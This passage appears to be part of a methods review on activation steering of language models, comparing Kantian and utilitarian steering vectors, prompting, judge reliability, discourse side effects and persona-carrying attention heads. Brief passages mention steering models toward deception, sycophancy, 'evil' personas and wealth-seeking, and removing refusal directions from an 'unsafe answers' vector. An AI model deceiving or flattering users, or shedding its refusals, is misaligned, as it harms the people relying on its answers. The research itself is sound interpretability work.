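Experimenters can test how much their result depends on which Kantian terms they count as style. They can run the regression once with a short list of solemn words, such as "duty", and again with a longer list that includes technical terms, such as "universal law", much as LMSYS compared different sets of features. If b stays near 40 with both lists, the choice of words hardly matters. If b falls from 40 to 10 when they add "universal law", the result depends on whether that phrase counts as style or as a reason. Someone then has to read the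 arguments in which the phrase appears, because collecting more answers won't settle the question.

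## Testing a vector against one built for a competing view

Rewriting is meant to remove style from an answer, and regression is meant to remove its effect from the score. Even when both succeed, a higher Kantian score may only show that the answer cites more moral principles of every kind. Xu and Sun check for this with what they call the competing-target test. They build a second vector in the same way for a rival theory, act utilitarianism, and score every answer for both theories. If the Kant vector controls Kantian reasoning in particular, it should raise the Kantian score more than the utilitarian vector does.

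### How the experiment works

The moral situations come from two public collections. MoReBench has dilemmas written by experts, and MoralChoice has scenarios with two possible actions. Xu and Sun used 64 situations to build the vectors, four to settle the details of the experiment, and eight new ones for the main test. They later repeated the most important comparison on another 24, for a total of 32 test situations.

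The models are Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The experimenters built vectors from the differences between each model's internal states under the neutral and the theory instructions. They used three methods, which gave almost the same direction: averaging the differences, finding their main direction, and training a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. They made separate vectors for each collection, sample of situations and position of the instruction, for a total of 48 per model, half for each theory.

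The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scores every answer twice, once for each theory. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria:

- whether the answer uses the theory's standard of right and wrong
- whether it applies that standard to the situation
- whether this reasoning supports the conclusion

The score is the total divided by six, so one point on a criterion is worth about 0.17. An answer can score well on both theories, and OLMo's unsteered answer about the student suspected of cheating scored 0.83 on each. When the prompt named Kantian ethics, the Kantian score rose to 1.00 and the utilitarian score fell to 0. Steering with either the Kant vector or the utilitarian vector left both scores at 0.83. The two steered answers repeat most of the unsteered one word for word and differ mainly at the end, where one mentions respect for students' rights and the other mentions due process.

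A Kantian score of 0.83 seems high for the unsteered answer, which doesn't mention universal rules or treating people as means. It also means a Kant vector can raise the score by only one rubric point.

### Selectivity and specificity

Write Y for a score, t for the target theory and c for its competitor. The vectors are v_t and v_c, and 0 stands for no steering. Selectivity is the rise in the target's score minus the rise in the competitor's score:

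selectivity(v_t) = [Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(0)] − [Y_c(v_t) − Y_c(0)]

Specificity compares the two vectors on one score:

specificity(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_c)

The table gives invented average scores for both vectors and both instructions.

| Invented averages | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Kant vector | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.58 | 0.68 |
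| Kantian instruction | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Utilitarian instruction | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The Kant vector raises the Kantian score by 0.22 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, so its selectivity is only 0.06. It would still count as a success in a conventional study if a random vector raised the Kantian score by 0.02. The utilitarian vector raises both scores by 0.18, so its selectivity is 0. Specificity is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04 for the Kant vector and 0.68 − 0.66 = 0.02 for the utilitarian vector.

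The average selectivity and the average specificity are both 0.03. The two averages are always equal, because the unsteered scores cancel when the two selectivities are added. Xu and Sun report this average. For the two instructions in the table it would be 0.83, so prompting would separate the theories, while steering would hardly separate them.

### Why the rival's vector is the better control

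Unlike a random vector, the utilitarian vector contains a general request for a theory, which can cancel out when the experimenter subtracts its effect on the Kantian score from the Kant vector's:

effect(v_K) − effect(v_U) = [specific(v_K) − specific(v_U)] + [general(v_K) − general(v_U)]

The second bracket is zero if both vectors carry the general request equally strongly. That is plausible, since the experimenters built them from the same situations by the same method, but not guaranteed. Suppose neither vector has a specific effect, and the Kant vector raises both scores by 0.20 while the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.10. Specificity is then +0.10 for Kant and −0.10 for utilitarianism. Reporting only the Kantian figure would falsely suggest a specific effect, while the average is correctly 0. If the general request also raised the utilitarian score only half as much as the Kantian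 one, the average would be 0.025 instead of 0.

High specificity doesn't prove that the reasons changed, because each vector may still add its own theory's vocabulary. Specificity near zero is easier to interpret because it means the judge detects no difference between the two vectors in either vocabulary or reasons.

### Showing that an effect is absent

A small average specificity doesn't prove that the vectors are interchangeable. If the estimate is 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.16, the true value could still be 0.16, which might be useful. Xu and Sun therefore use an equivalence test.

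They set the margin at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half of one rubric point, and count a vector as useful only if it produces a gain of at least 1/12 on its own theory. For each method of building vectors and each dose, they calculate one specificity value per situation. They then resample the situations 10,000 times to find an upper bound that the true average should exceed only 5% of the time. If the bound is below 1/12, they class the effect as smaller than the margin. If the estimate is at least 1/12 and reliably above zero, they class the effect as specific to the theory. Otherwise, they class it as undetermined.

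With only eight situations, resampling can understate the uncertainty, so they added an exact test based on the signs of the eight values. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, so the test's p-value cannot be lower than 1/256, or about 0.004.

### What prompting and steering did

In the main test, prompting had a selectivity between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and on whether the instruction defined the theory or only named it. Every steering setting with a positive dose fell below the margin in all three models. The table gives the results for the averaged vectors at the highest dose, pooled over all 32 situations.

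| Model | Selectivity of prompting (theory defined) | Average specificity of the vectors | Upper bound (margin 0.083) | Identical answers from both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The identical answers are useful evidence because they don't depend on the judge. If the Kant and utilitarian vectors produce the same text, there is no difference to score. At half this dose, the share of identical answers in the main test was about 20% in Llama and OLMo and 59% in Qwen. The two prompts never produced identical answers.

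However, a vector too weak to change anything would also pass an equivalence test. In Qwen, most of the identical answers were the same as the unsteered answer. The highest dose in the main test was only a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length (the length the subtraction gives before rescaling). None of the settings met Xu and Sun's standard for a useful vector. The main test therefore shows that weak steering doesn't separate the theories, which is less surprising than the same result for strong steering.

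Its small effects also show how easily a few examples can mislead. Three steering settings had met the standard on the four situations used to settle the details, raising their own theory's score by 0.09 to 0.10. On the eight new situations, the same settings lowered that score by 0.02 to 0.07.

Xu and Sun then tested stronger steering. At their natural length, the averaged vectors had specificities of 0.02 to 0.03. Llama's was clearly below the margin, and the other two were undetermined. At twice that length, OLMo's specificity reached 0.14, above the margin, but the quality of its answers fell too far. Llama's specificity was 0.06 and Qwen's was 0.05, both undetermined. Stronger steering may therefore separate the theories slightly, but at most about a sixth as much as prompting does. Even in OLMo, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kant vector more than the utilitarian one.

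### What the two vectors have in common

Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that separates them:

shared part: s = (v_K + v_U) / 2

specific part: d = (v_K − v_U) / 2

The Kant vector v_K is then s + d, and the utilitarian vector v_U is s − d. Suppose v_K is (0.975, 0.224) and v_U is (0.975, −0.224), each of length one. The shared part s is (0.975, 0), and the specific part d is (0, 0.224), which accounts for 0.224² ≈ 5% of each vector's squared length.

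In the three models, the real figure was 5% to 8%. Because this figure is squared, it makes a small part look smaller, so 5% doesn't mean that only 5% of the vector's effect is Kantian. In the example, the specific part is 22% as long as the whole vector. If effects grow in proportion to the dose, steering with the whole vector separates the theories about 22% as well as steering with the same dose of the specific part alone.

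To find out what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun recorded the models' internal states under other instructions. The shared part pointed in a direction similar to the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. It was less similar to the effect of a non-moral paragraph as long as the theories' definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics and two contract theories also contained the shared part, as did the effect of an instruction to take an economic or legal perspective. This suggests that the shared part represents a general request to reason from some framework, ethical or not.

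That request was not neutral between Kant and utilitarianism. Adding only the shared part moved answers toward Kant by a seventh to a third of prompting's selectivity. A random vector of the same length also moved them toward Kant, by about a tenth of that selectivity, and the shared part was clearly stronger than the random vector only in OLMo. Some of the apparent Kantian effect therefore arises because the disturbance from steering lowers these models' utilitarian scores more than their Kantian ones.

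*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* also reports substantial overlap. Across 13 models and six moral systems, it finds that each system has its own direction, but that one system's direction can substitute for another's in interventions. It interprets the shared part as moral endorsement, whereas Xu and Sun interpret it as a request to apply a theory. A vector for the shared part should make a model approve of more actions if it represents endorsement, and cite more theories if it represents the request.

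In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split vectors into parts without using a vector built for a competing view. They train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild many individual differences in internal states from a few basic directions. In a vector meant to represent unsafe answers, they found directions for refusing requests. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour. The same method might separate a solemn Kantian tone from Kantian reasons, but a judge would still have to label the directions.

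We can also steer with the specific part, d, alone. At its natural length, d recovered about a tenth of the selectivity of prompting, no more than a random vector as long as the original Kant vector. Longer versions of d recovered between a quarter and four tenths before coherence or factual accuracy fell too far, while a random vector of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times its natural length, d recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen, but the answers were unacceptably poor, and OLMo's answers ran on until they reached the length limit.

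This is the study's best evidence that steering can favour one theory over the other, but it depends partly on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, edits toward Kant along this direction had no effect or a slightly negative effect on the scores for Llama and OLMo.

Xu and Sun also tried copying the effect of a prompt directly. They took the internal state of the last prompt token from a run with a Kantian instruction and inserted it, at every layer, into a run without one. The model then assigned the same probabilities to the first token of its answer as it did with the instruction, but the complete answers showed at most 2% of the selectivity that prompting produced. The instruction seems to work through the states at its own words, which the model can use throughout its answer. A vector taken from the last token lacks most of that information.

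### Steering toward optimism or pessimism

If the problem were the method for building vectors or the choice of layer, no pair of vectors would pass the test. Xu and Sun therefore repeated the procedure for optimistic and pessimistic tones, using another rubric that scored each answer for both outlooks. The table compares the average specificity of the two pairs of vectors at equal multiples of their natural length.

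| Model | Theories, natural length | Theories, twice that length | Tones, natural length | Tones, twice that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

At the larger dose, the tone vectors passed the margin in every model and recovered 0.25 to 0.4 of the effect of tone prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar figures, between 0.18 and 0.27. Each tone vector also moved answers toward its own tone, whereas the theory vectors did not move answers toward their own theories. A vector built this way and added at this layer can therefore control the quality it is named after.

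The difference between the pairs is less certain in Llama and OLMo than the averages suggest, because the 95% intervals at the larger dose overlap. For OLMo, they run from 0.08 to 0.20 for the theories and from 0.14 to 0.32 for the tones.

The experiment can't show that steering changes style more easily than content, because it compares only one pair of each, and the two tone vectors are much less similar than the two theory vectors. Optimism and pessimism are opposites, while Kantianism and utilitarianism are both answers to a request for a moral theory. The cosine, which measures how closely two directions agree (1 is complete agreement), is 0.2 to 0.5 for the tones and 0.85 to 0.90 for the theories. That difference could explain the result whether or not tone counts as style.

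Optimism is also partly a matter of content, because an optimistic answer may predict better outcomes. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by steering toward two tones that are not opposites, such as solemn and academic, or toward opposite claims written in the same tone. If the solemn and academic vectors were interchangeable, the cause would be the shared request, not the difference between style and content.

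### How far to trust the scores

No human readers checked the scores, and the judge and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed weakly even on what matters most, whether an answer applied Kant's theory to the situation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement on this was 0.02 for Llama, −0.32 for OLMo and −0.17 for Qwen. For utilitarianism, the figures were 0.56, 0.51 and 0.38. Claude's Kantian scores were also lower than the judge's by 0.26 to 0.39 on average, or around two rubric points.

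If both judges detect a difference despite such disagreement, it is probably large, as it is for prompting. Small effects are harder to trust. In OLMo and Qwen, the judges even disagreed about whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score.

The rubric's checks did not include a Kantian argument in plain words, so some of the selectivity of prompting (0.74 to 0.98) may come from vocabulary. But vocabulary alone would not easily explain why the utilitarian scores fell sharply under a Kantian instruction, unless the judge overlooked welfare arguments written in Kantian language.

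The study also covers a narrow range of methods. Every vector in the main test acted at one layer. Tests at other layers produced one specificity above the margin, 0.09 in Llama at layer 26, but the result did not recur at neighbouring layers. Adding vectors at three layers at once had a similar effect to a larger dose at one. Xu and Sun did not test trained edits, whose values an optimiser adjusts until they produce the desired answers. Their results apply to vectors made by subtraction in three small models and don't show that internal edits can never separate two ethical theories.

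### Rule framing and verdicts

Two other studies from 2026 report more control over moral reasoning. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked models whether an action was acceptable, mentioning either a rule ("Given the social rule that...") or the outcomes for those involved. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one direction in the internal states distinguished the two kinds of question, and another distinguished acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The two directions were almost unrelated.

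Recognising a framing is easier than reasoning within it. Shi's classifier was 100% accurate on the original question templates, but so was one that only counted words. On 32 newly written questions, the accuracy of Shi's classifier fell to 59%, while a list of keywords reached 75%. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) similarly found in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* that classifiers for five ethical theories depended partly on surface features of the test questions.

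Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the framing direction changed its verdicts. At a moderate dose, it moved the balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" about 2.3 times as much as two random vectors did. One test used ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences supported opposite verdicts. Steering raised accuracy on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven and changed none of the verdicts on the consequence questions. Shi concludes that the vector did more than make the model approve of everything.

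That conclusion is weak. In the published example, the right verdict is "acceptable" for the rule question and "unacceptable" for the consequence question. If the other nine follow the same pattern, a general push toward approval would also correct rule questions. Steering also pushed the model toward approval on the consequence questions, and Shi suggests that the model was too confident there for its verdicts to change. Two tables in the paper are also inconsistent. At the same layer and dose, steering makes the model more approving of permitted actions on rule questions in one table and less approving in the other.

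Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to moral framing, and says that distinguishing two ways of asking a question is not the same as adopting a moral theory. That claim is compatible with Xu and Sun's results. A direction can change a model's verdict without changing the reasons the model would give for it, and Shi did not score those reasons.

### Control over which theory an answer names

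Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, make the stronger claim that a user can set the balance between the theories, for example at 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological. They find places in the network where components relevant to both theories feed into components linked to only one, and block the unwanted route. They then compare the network's internal states when the deontological route is blocked with those when the utilitarian route is blocked. This gives a direction u for utilitarianism and a direction d for deontology at each layer involved.

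As the model writes, they adjust its state h along a = d − u by just enough to produce the requested balance:

change in h = {[log(deontological share / utilitarian share) − a·h] / ‖a‖²} × a

For an 80:20 balance, the logarithm is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If a·h is currently 0.5 and ‖a‖² is 2, the multiplier is (−1.39 − 0.5)/2 = −0.94, and the adjusted state has a·h = −1.39. Unlike a fixed dose, the correction shrinks as the state nears the right balance. It also changes the state only along the difference between the theories, which is close to the approach that Xu and Sun's results support.

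The formula guarantees the balance only inside the network, so Yuan and colleagues measured it in the model's answers. They told the model to give a verdict and then one sentence of explanation beginning "From a deontology perspective" or "From a utilitarianism perspective", and measured the probability of each theory's name after the words "From a". In Llama-2-7B, the average probability stayed within five percentage points of the requested balance at all 11 settings, but in Vicuna-7B it was up to 14 points off.

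Blocking a route without further adjustment was less reliable. In Llama, it raised the utilitarian probability from 62% to 84% when the target was utilitarianism and lowered it to 20% when the target was deontology. But in Vicuna, targeting utilitarianism lowered the probability from 81% to 61%.

These results show control over the theory the model names, which is the easiest level of content to change. The method is also tailored to that measure, because it selects some of the components to block by how closely their weights match the model's output weights for the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism". The measure splits 100% between the two names, so it cannot show whether steering strengthens both kinds of reasoning or neither.

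Two further checks looked at more than the name of the theory. In the first, human annotators judged whether explanations matched the theory they named, and accepted 81 of 100 from Llama and 85 of 100 from Vicuna. In the second, Llama chose between a principle of never violating rights and a principle of maximising welfare, and its choices closely followed the requested balance. Llama answered only A or B, so the names of the theories could not have produced this result. However, the test repeated one general question and did not require Llama to apply either principle to a case.

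The annotators' figures are harder to interpret because the annotators saw the theory's name and could have matched it to familiar vocabulary. Even when an explanation is genuinely utilitarian, steering might have contributed little beyond the first few words. Once the model has written "From a utilitarianism perspective", those words are part of the text it continues from and can act like a prompt. Xu and Sun found that prompts separate the theories very well.

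That would reconcile the two studies. Xu and Sun's neutral instruction doesn't ask for a theory's name, so a vector has to change the argument without that help. They tested a direction between the two theories and found only a modest effect, but they did not use Yuan and colleagues' models, method of finding directions or continuous adjustment. A direct test of the disagreement would apply that adjustment to answers that are not allowed to name a theory, then score the reasons for both theories.

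## What steering changes in wording and discourse

A vector built for a rival theory can show whether steering favours Kant over utilitarianism, but not how it changes the writing. Several studies from 2026 examine the writing by scoring answers for features such as formality, counting particular words, or looking for the parts of the network that produce a persona.

### Fifteen features of an answer

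The broadest of these studies, *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, University of Copenhagen, 2026), steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 8,284 questions from 11 datasets. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as seeking wealth, preferring a small reward now, or endorsing average utilitarianism, and pairs each question with two opposing responses. The steering vector is the difference between the model's states after reading the question with each response. The study applied this vector at eight strengths, four toward the behaviour and four away from it.

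To decide what to measure, the researchers asked a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to name the differences between 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers. It produced 1,028 names, which one person merged into 26 dimensions. The judge then scored answers on each dimension from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). A human scored 120 pairs in the same way, and the researchers kept the 15 dimensions on which the human and the judge agreed well enough about the direction of change.

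| Dimension | What a high score means | Change in steered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The text has more than one reading | Rose in 94% of tests |
| Contradiction | Its claims cannot all be true | Rose in 91% |
| Metaphors | It uses words figuratively | Rose in 76% |
| Repetition | It repeats itself without adding anything | Rose in 61% |
| Dialogic approach | It leaves room for other views | Tended to rise |
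| Self-referentiality | It mentions its own nature or limits | Tended to rise |
| Formality | It reads like professional writing | Fell in 46%, rose in 30% |
| Claims supported by evidence | It cites facts, sources or authorities | Fell in 49%, rose in 33% |
| Reasoning depth | It explains why, in several steps | Rose in Qwen, fell in Llama and Gemma |
| Contextualization | It tells the reader how to interpret what it says | Rose in Qwen, fell in Llama and Gemma |
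| Terminology use | It uses technical vocabulary | Mixed |
| Evaluative language | It calls things good or bad | Mixed |
| Personalisation | It refers to the reader's own situation | Mixed |
| Emotional tone | It expresses feeling | Mixed |
| Alternative options | It suggests a different course of action | Mixed |

Three models, 11 datasets and 15 dimensions give 495 tests, and 424 of them (86%) showed a significant shift. With hundreds of questions per dataset, a significant shift can still be small. The study therefore also reports how consistently the scores moved in one direction, from 0 (no consistent direction) to 1 (always the same direction). The averages were about 0.80 for ambiguity, 0.75 for contradiction and 0.37 for metaphors. If every change were equally large, 0.80 would mean that 90% of the answers whose ambiguity changed became more ambiguous. But this measure ignores answers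 whose scores did not change, and most answers contained no ambiguity, contradiction or metaphor.

Each test combines answers steered toward a behaviour with answers steered away from it, so opposite effects partly cancel. If contradiction still rises, the cause may be the disturbance to the model rather than the behaviour. The study did not check this by steering with a random vector. Its conclusion also includes the claim that steered answers use less terminology, which contradicts its results, where terminology use sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

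Some shifts in discourse follow from a changed answer. When asked whether it would say AI will bring only benefits, the unsteered Qwen said no and listed job losses, bias and privacy. The steered model said yes, and added only that the statement was positive and forward-looking. Its reasoning depth fell from 2 to 0, but its disagreement also fell.

Ethical stance, hedging and neutrality also matter in philosophical answers, but they were among the dimensions discarded because the human and the judge agreed too little on them. Agreement on the remaining dimensions was only moderate. Corrected for chance, it was 0.41 for terminology, 0.43 for formality and 0.49 for reasoning depth.

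### Why perplexity misses these changes

Researchers often use perplexity to check for side effects of steering. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P(token) over a text, and it measures how unexpected the text is to a language model. Broken text usually contains unlikely tokens and scores high. But perplexity can miss a shift from formal to casual wording, or from a reasoned "yes" to a bare one, because both versions can be equally predictable. As a single number, it also can't show which feature changed. In the Copenhagen study, perplexity's highest correlation with any of the 15 dimensions was 0.38, for contextualization in Qwen.

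Perplexity can fail to detect incoherence. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether they strengthened or suppressed a trait, but coherence collapsed much faster when they strengthened it.

Steering can greatly change the length of answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering toward compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high steering strengths, while steering toward honesty left length stable. Adarsh and colleagues found correlations of up to about 0.6 between word count and their discourse scores, so a rise in "reasoning depth" may partly reflect longer answers.

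### Restoring the style with a second vector

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to reverse the side effects while keeping the behaviour. For formality, they built a vector in the usual way from unsteered answers that the judge had scored 2 and others it had scored 0. They added or subtracted this formality vector, v_d, alongside the behaviour vector, v_b:

h → h + αv_b ± k|α|v_d

The correction grows with the dose α, and k sets its relative strength. Adding v_d at a different layer, or removing the part of v_d that points along v_b, performed about as well as the original version.

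The test covered six dimensions and used only answers that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other. For each answer, k was increased until the score returned to its unsteered value. This worked in 78% of 11,833 cases. The success rate was 93% for evaluative language, 86% for terminology, 83% for formality and 48% for repetition. For reasoning depth, it was 96% when steering had added depth but only 63% when steering had reduced it.

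The behaviour check compared the scores the model assigned to the two options before it chose a token. In about 93% of the successful corrections, the model still preferred the same option. The exception was adding formality to Qwen, where only 61% kept the same preference. This check doesn't cover the reasons given for the choice.

Both headline figures are somewhat generous. They use whichever of the three versions did best for each dimension, model and direction, and the 93% covers only answers whose style was restored. At most about 72% of the selected answers (0.78 × 0.93) therefore both regained their style and kept their preference. Trying several values of k also gives a noisy judge several chances to report a success. When the researchers read 484 successful corrections, 74% had no obvious defect and 16% repeated themselves.

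### Is reasoning depth style or content?

Restoring "discourse" sometimes changed what an answer argued, and so changed its content. In one example, two people quarreling over a ten-dollar bill offer it to the model to end the dispute. The steered Qwen said only that it would accept. After the researchers added the reasoning-depth vector, it also argued that a neutral third party could end the quarrel, and then that a mediator might be better.

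Adarsh and colleagues have a case for how they classify reasoning depth, because it measures how much an answer explains, not what it concludes. Two opposed arguments can be equally deep. For example, the plain welfare answer about lying to a friend and the plain Kantian one both give connected reasons, so they might receive the same depth score. An experimenter asking which theory an answer uses could reasonably hold depth constant. But if the question is whether steering made the model reason at all, restoring the original depth would remove the effect being measured.

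Contradiction, evidence and alternative options raise the same difficulty. In one pair of answers, Qwen rejects the claim that only total happiness matters. The unsteered answer names Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill as supporters of the view, while the steered answer makes a similar argument without naming them. The judge scored this as a loss of evidence, from 2 to 0. Someone studying moral reasoning might say that the answer lost a citation but kept its argument.

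Even a change in terminology can alter the substance of an answer. When the researchers restored technical vocabulary to an answer about the use of force, the new text also gained two theories (utilitarianism and realism in international relations) and an example (pre-emptive strikes).

The boundary between style and substance is also hard to draw in work on imitating authors. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model paraphrase a passage while reversing one aspect of its style. The model could reliably change tone or vocabulary alone, but changing structure or perspective tended to cause other changes too. This favours defining register narrowly when the aim is to separate it from reasons.

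### Using the second vector as a control

Subtracting a vector for Kantian register could help show whether a Kant vector changes more than register. An experimenter would steer the model with the Kant vector, subtract enough of the register vector to return the style score to its unsteered level, and then score the content. If the content score stayed high, vocabulary alone would be a poor explanation for it.

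Adarsh and colleagues rescored the discourse dimension and checked the preferred option, but did not have a judge score the reasons again. No published study appears to have run the full test.

An experimenter could build the register vector by adapting Tran and colleagues' method. They would write passages in Kantian words, paraphrase each in plain words while keeping the same reasons, and average the differences between the model's internal states on the two versions. Half the passages should argue from welfare, so that the vector doesn't also encode Kantian arguments.

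These invented averages show two possible outcomes:

| Condition | Style score | Content score if the reasons changed | Content score if only the words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Kant vector | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Kant vector minus register vector | 12 | 42 | 9 |

In the first outcome, most of the content gain survives, and the eight-point fall could come from the judge still responding slightly to vocabulary. In the second, the gain disappears. As with a neutral rewrite, this means either that steering changed only the words or that the correction also removed the reasons.

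A prompt can help test whether subtracting the register vector removes Kantian wording without removing a Kantian argument. The experimenter instructs the unsteered model to reason as a Kantian, then subtracts the vector. The content score should stay high. If it collapses, the subtraction is too destructive to use as a control. The experimenter can also add the register vector to an unsteered model, which should raise the style score and leave the content score almost unchanged.

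Experimenters should choose the strength k on a separate set of questions, using only the style score. Otherwise they could keep adjusting k until the content result looked right.

A neutral rewrite rewords the existing answer, but this method generates a new one, so the model may choose different reasons as it writes. The result is therefore evidence about the combined effect of the two vectors, and can't prove what the original steered answer argued.

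### Attention heads that carry a persona

Izawa and colleagues looked for the source of a persona in the network's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer contains many heads and adds their outputs together.

They first compared the direction of each persona vector across layers. The direction changed sharply after the attention step in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, then stayed almost constant. They then scored each attention head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution and the layer's whole persona vector. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 0), which add up to (4, 0). Their scores are 12, 2 and 2, so the first head accounts for most of the vector.

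In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. Izawa and colleagues named them Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of them raised trait scores. In Qwen, switching off high-scoring heads made prompted personas much weaker, while coherence and exam scores stayed stable. Switching off random heads did not have this effect on personas.

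Steering only these heads also damaged the text less. With coherence kept at 80 or above, the average humour score in Qwen could reach 60.7 when steering the three heads, compared with 17.8 when steering at the usual point after the layer. In tests that strengthened and suppressed each of six traits, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and nine of 12 in Llama.

If these heads carry mainly style, a high persona score may require little change in content. But the evidence doesn't fully support the name. Izawa and colleagues infer from stable scores on a multiple-choice exam that the heads have little effect on facts, but those scores don't show whether the claims and reasons in written answers changed. Hallucination and sycophancy can both involve false claims, so heads that control them may carry content too. The researchers also conclude that harmful responses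 "are not just stylistic artifacts", because strengthening harmful traits through the heads sometimes damaged exam scores and instruction-following more than ordinary steering did.

Another possibility is that the heads pass on the persona instruction. Switching them off would then weaken a persona whether the instruction concerned jokes or beliefs. Researchers could decide between these explanations by steering the heads toward an ethical theory and scoring neutral rewrites of the answers. In larger models, they would also need to examine more than three heads, since Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B had such heads in several layers.

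### Counting a vocabulary

Word counts are cruder than a judge but easier to check. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) used them to study how models describe their own processing. The prompts asked the model for 1,000 numbered observations of what happened when it considered the question "what are you?" Dadfar built the steering vector from the word "glint", subtracting the model's state when the word described light on a lake from its state when the word described the model itself.

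Dadfar mainly measured how many introspective words, such as "shimmer" and "pulse", appeared per 1,000 characters. In Llama-3.1-70B, steering raised this rate from 13.84 to 16.59 under a neutral prompt, and from 10.50 to 13.55 under a prompt stating that the model had no inner life. Steering did not significantly change the rate of mechanical terms used as a control, such as "statistical" and "pattern-matching", so a general increase in technical or abstract words is unlikely to explain the result.

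Steering the smaller 8B model along five random directions produced detached, third-person descriptions instead of first-person ones. Dadfar gives excerpts but not their word densities, so this control is less informative than the mechanical vocabulary. Changing the prompt had about twice the effect of steering.

Dadfar excluded nine of the 50 steered runs under the neutral prompt because they had fallen into loops, and repetition inflates the count. Including them would have raised the effect only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65 standard deviations, but repetition could matter more in other cases. The welfare answer in Kantian words uses "duty", "maxim" or "moral law" four times in 61 words, or 6.6 times per 100 words. If a model stuck in a loop repeated the final sentence about the moral law ten more times, the density would rise to 8.2 without any new idea.

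The density also depends on which terms are counted. With the same three terms, the Kantian answer in Kantian words scores only 4.5 per 100 words, less than the welfare answer. Adding "universal law" and "merely as a means" to the list raises its density to 7.5. Both densities measure register, not which answer has the Kantian argument.

Another problem with raw word counts is that they grow with text length. In Dadfar's data, the count of "the" correlated more strongly with one measure of internal activity than the count of any introspective word did, apparently because both the count and the measure grew with length. Experimenters can therefore report word density (count relative to text length), results for a few ordinary control words, and a measure of repetition. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) measures vocabulary variety with entropy, which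 falls when a text repeats the same words.

### Which traits steer most easily

Some styles are among the easiest traits to steer, but others are hard. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 stylistic traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten traits steered most effectively in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and third-person narration were among the ten steered least effectively. The easier traits tend to be common in chatbot answers and affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

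Many steering vectors that worked on short general questions worked less well when the model had to write summaries or emails. Because Subbiah and colleagues compared styles only with other styles, their results can't show that style is easier to steer than content.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made a wider comparison, covering 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100.

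| Type of behaviour | Average score with steering | Average score with prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting results varied widely, with steering reliably producing double spacing but often doing worse than prompting on capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering strengthens dispositions the model already has but does poorly at supplying the knowledge needed to play a particular person.

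These are final scores rather than gains, and a chatbot may seem agreeable and conscientious before steering. The ranking also changed within the paper when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, with character types and formatting reaching higher peaks than personality traits. In Xu and Sun's experiment, tone vectors separated better than theory vectors, but this doesn't settle the comparison either, because the tones were opposites.

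Neither Subbiah and colleagues nor Bas and Novak tested an ethical theory. Kantian ethics involves a stern manner, which resembles a disposition, and specific doctrines, which a model has to recall and apply. If Bas and Novak's explanation is right, a steering vector may produce the manner more easily than the doctrines.

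## Decisions, checkable answers and transfer as signs of changed reasoning

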